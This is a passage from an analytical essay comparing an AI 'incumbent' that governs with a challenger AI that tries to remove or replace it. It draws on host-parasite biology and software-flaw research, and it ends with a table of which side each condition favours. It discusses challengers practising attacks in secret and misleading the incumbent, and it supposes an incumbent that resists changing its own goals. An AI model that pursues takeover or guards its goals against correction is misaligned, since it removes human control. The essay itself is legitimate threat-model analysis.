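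The strongest objections concern the word "finite". A genome of 10,000 bases has about 10^6,020 possible sequences, which is finite but far too many to prepare for individually. Socher replies that only about 40,000 kinds of virus are viable, but that number comes from an AI search tool and deserves little weight. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* points out that defenders also have to consider how weaknesses combine. A system with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of parts and 166 million groups of three. A defender can reduce these numbers by isolating or removing parts.

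*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result also assumes that any fixed system has a finite number of flaws. An incumbent that kept learning and building would not be a fixed system. If its changes added 20 flaws a month and it removed half of its flaws at the end of each month, the number remaining would settle at about 20. If it removed 90%, the number would settle at about two. Mozilla acknowledges a related risk that AI-written code may become too complicated for people to understand, and that the difficulty of finding its flaws may grow as fast as the tools improve.

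Some weaknesses may be impossible to remove without losing something essential, as with PKR, which can't stop binding eIF2α. An AI that governs has to take in outside information and act on it, so others can mislead it even if it checks what it learns. KataGo's developers could shrink its blind spot but not eliminate it. An incumbent could probably close most ordinary software flaws, but errors in its judgement seem likelier to last. The evidence from today's software doesn't settle even the claim about ordinary flaws. In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), Josh Aas, who works on internet security, writes that nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

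### The conditions compared

The rows in this table are not equally important, so counting them won't show which side would win. A challenger that needed many attempts but could make only one would fail, even if every other row favored it.

| Condition | In biology | For a challenger | Which side the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | A parasite can make billions of copies a day | Copies need computing power that the incumbent may control | Incumbent |
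| Failed attempts | They cost the parasite almost nothing | One could expose the challenger, unless it can practise in secret | Incumbent |
| Speed of adaptation | The parasite usually evolves faster | The side with more computing power probably adapts faster | Incumbent, usually |
| Self-inspection | Hosts can't examine or redesign themselves, except people to a limited extent | The incumbent can, though it may fear changing its own goals | Incumbent |
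| What counts as success | Surviving and spreading | Removing the incumbent or taking its place | Incumbent |
| Source of new methods | Mutation and selection | Design, if the challenger knows enough about its target | Challenger |
| Variety among hosts | Differences stop one parasite from infecting them all | Identical copies share every weakness, but also every repair | Challenger, until the incumbent makes repairs |
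| Experience of attack | Host defences have survived a very long history of parasites | The incumbent's defences may never have faced a serious test | Challenger |
| Closing weaknesses | Slow, and some can't change without harming the host | Fast for ordinary flaws, doubtful for errors of judgement | Incumbent for the first, unclear for the second |
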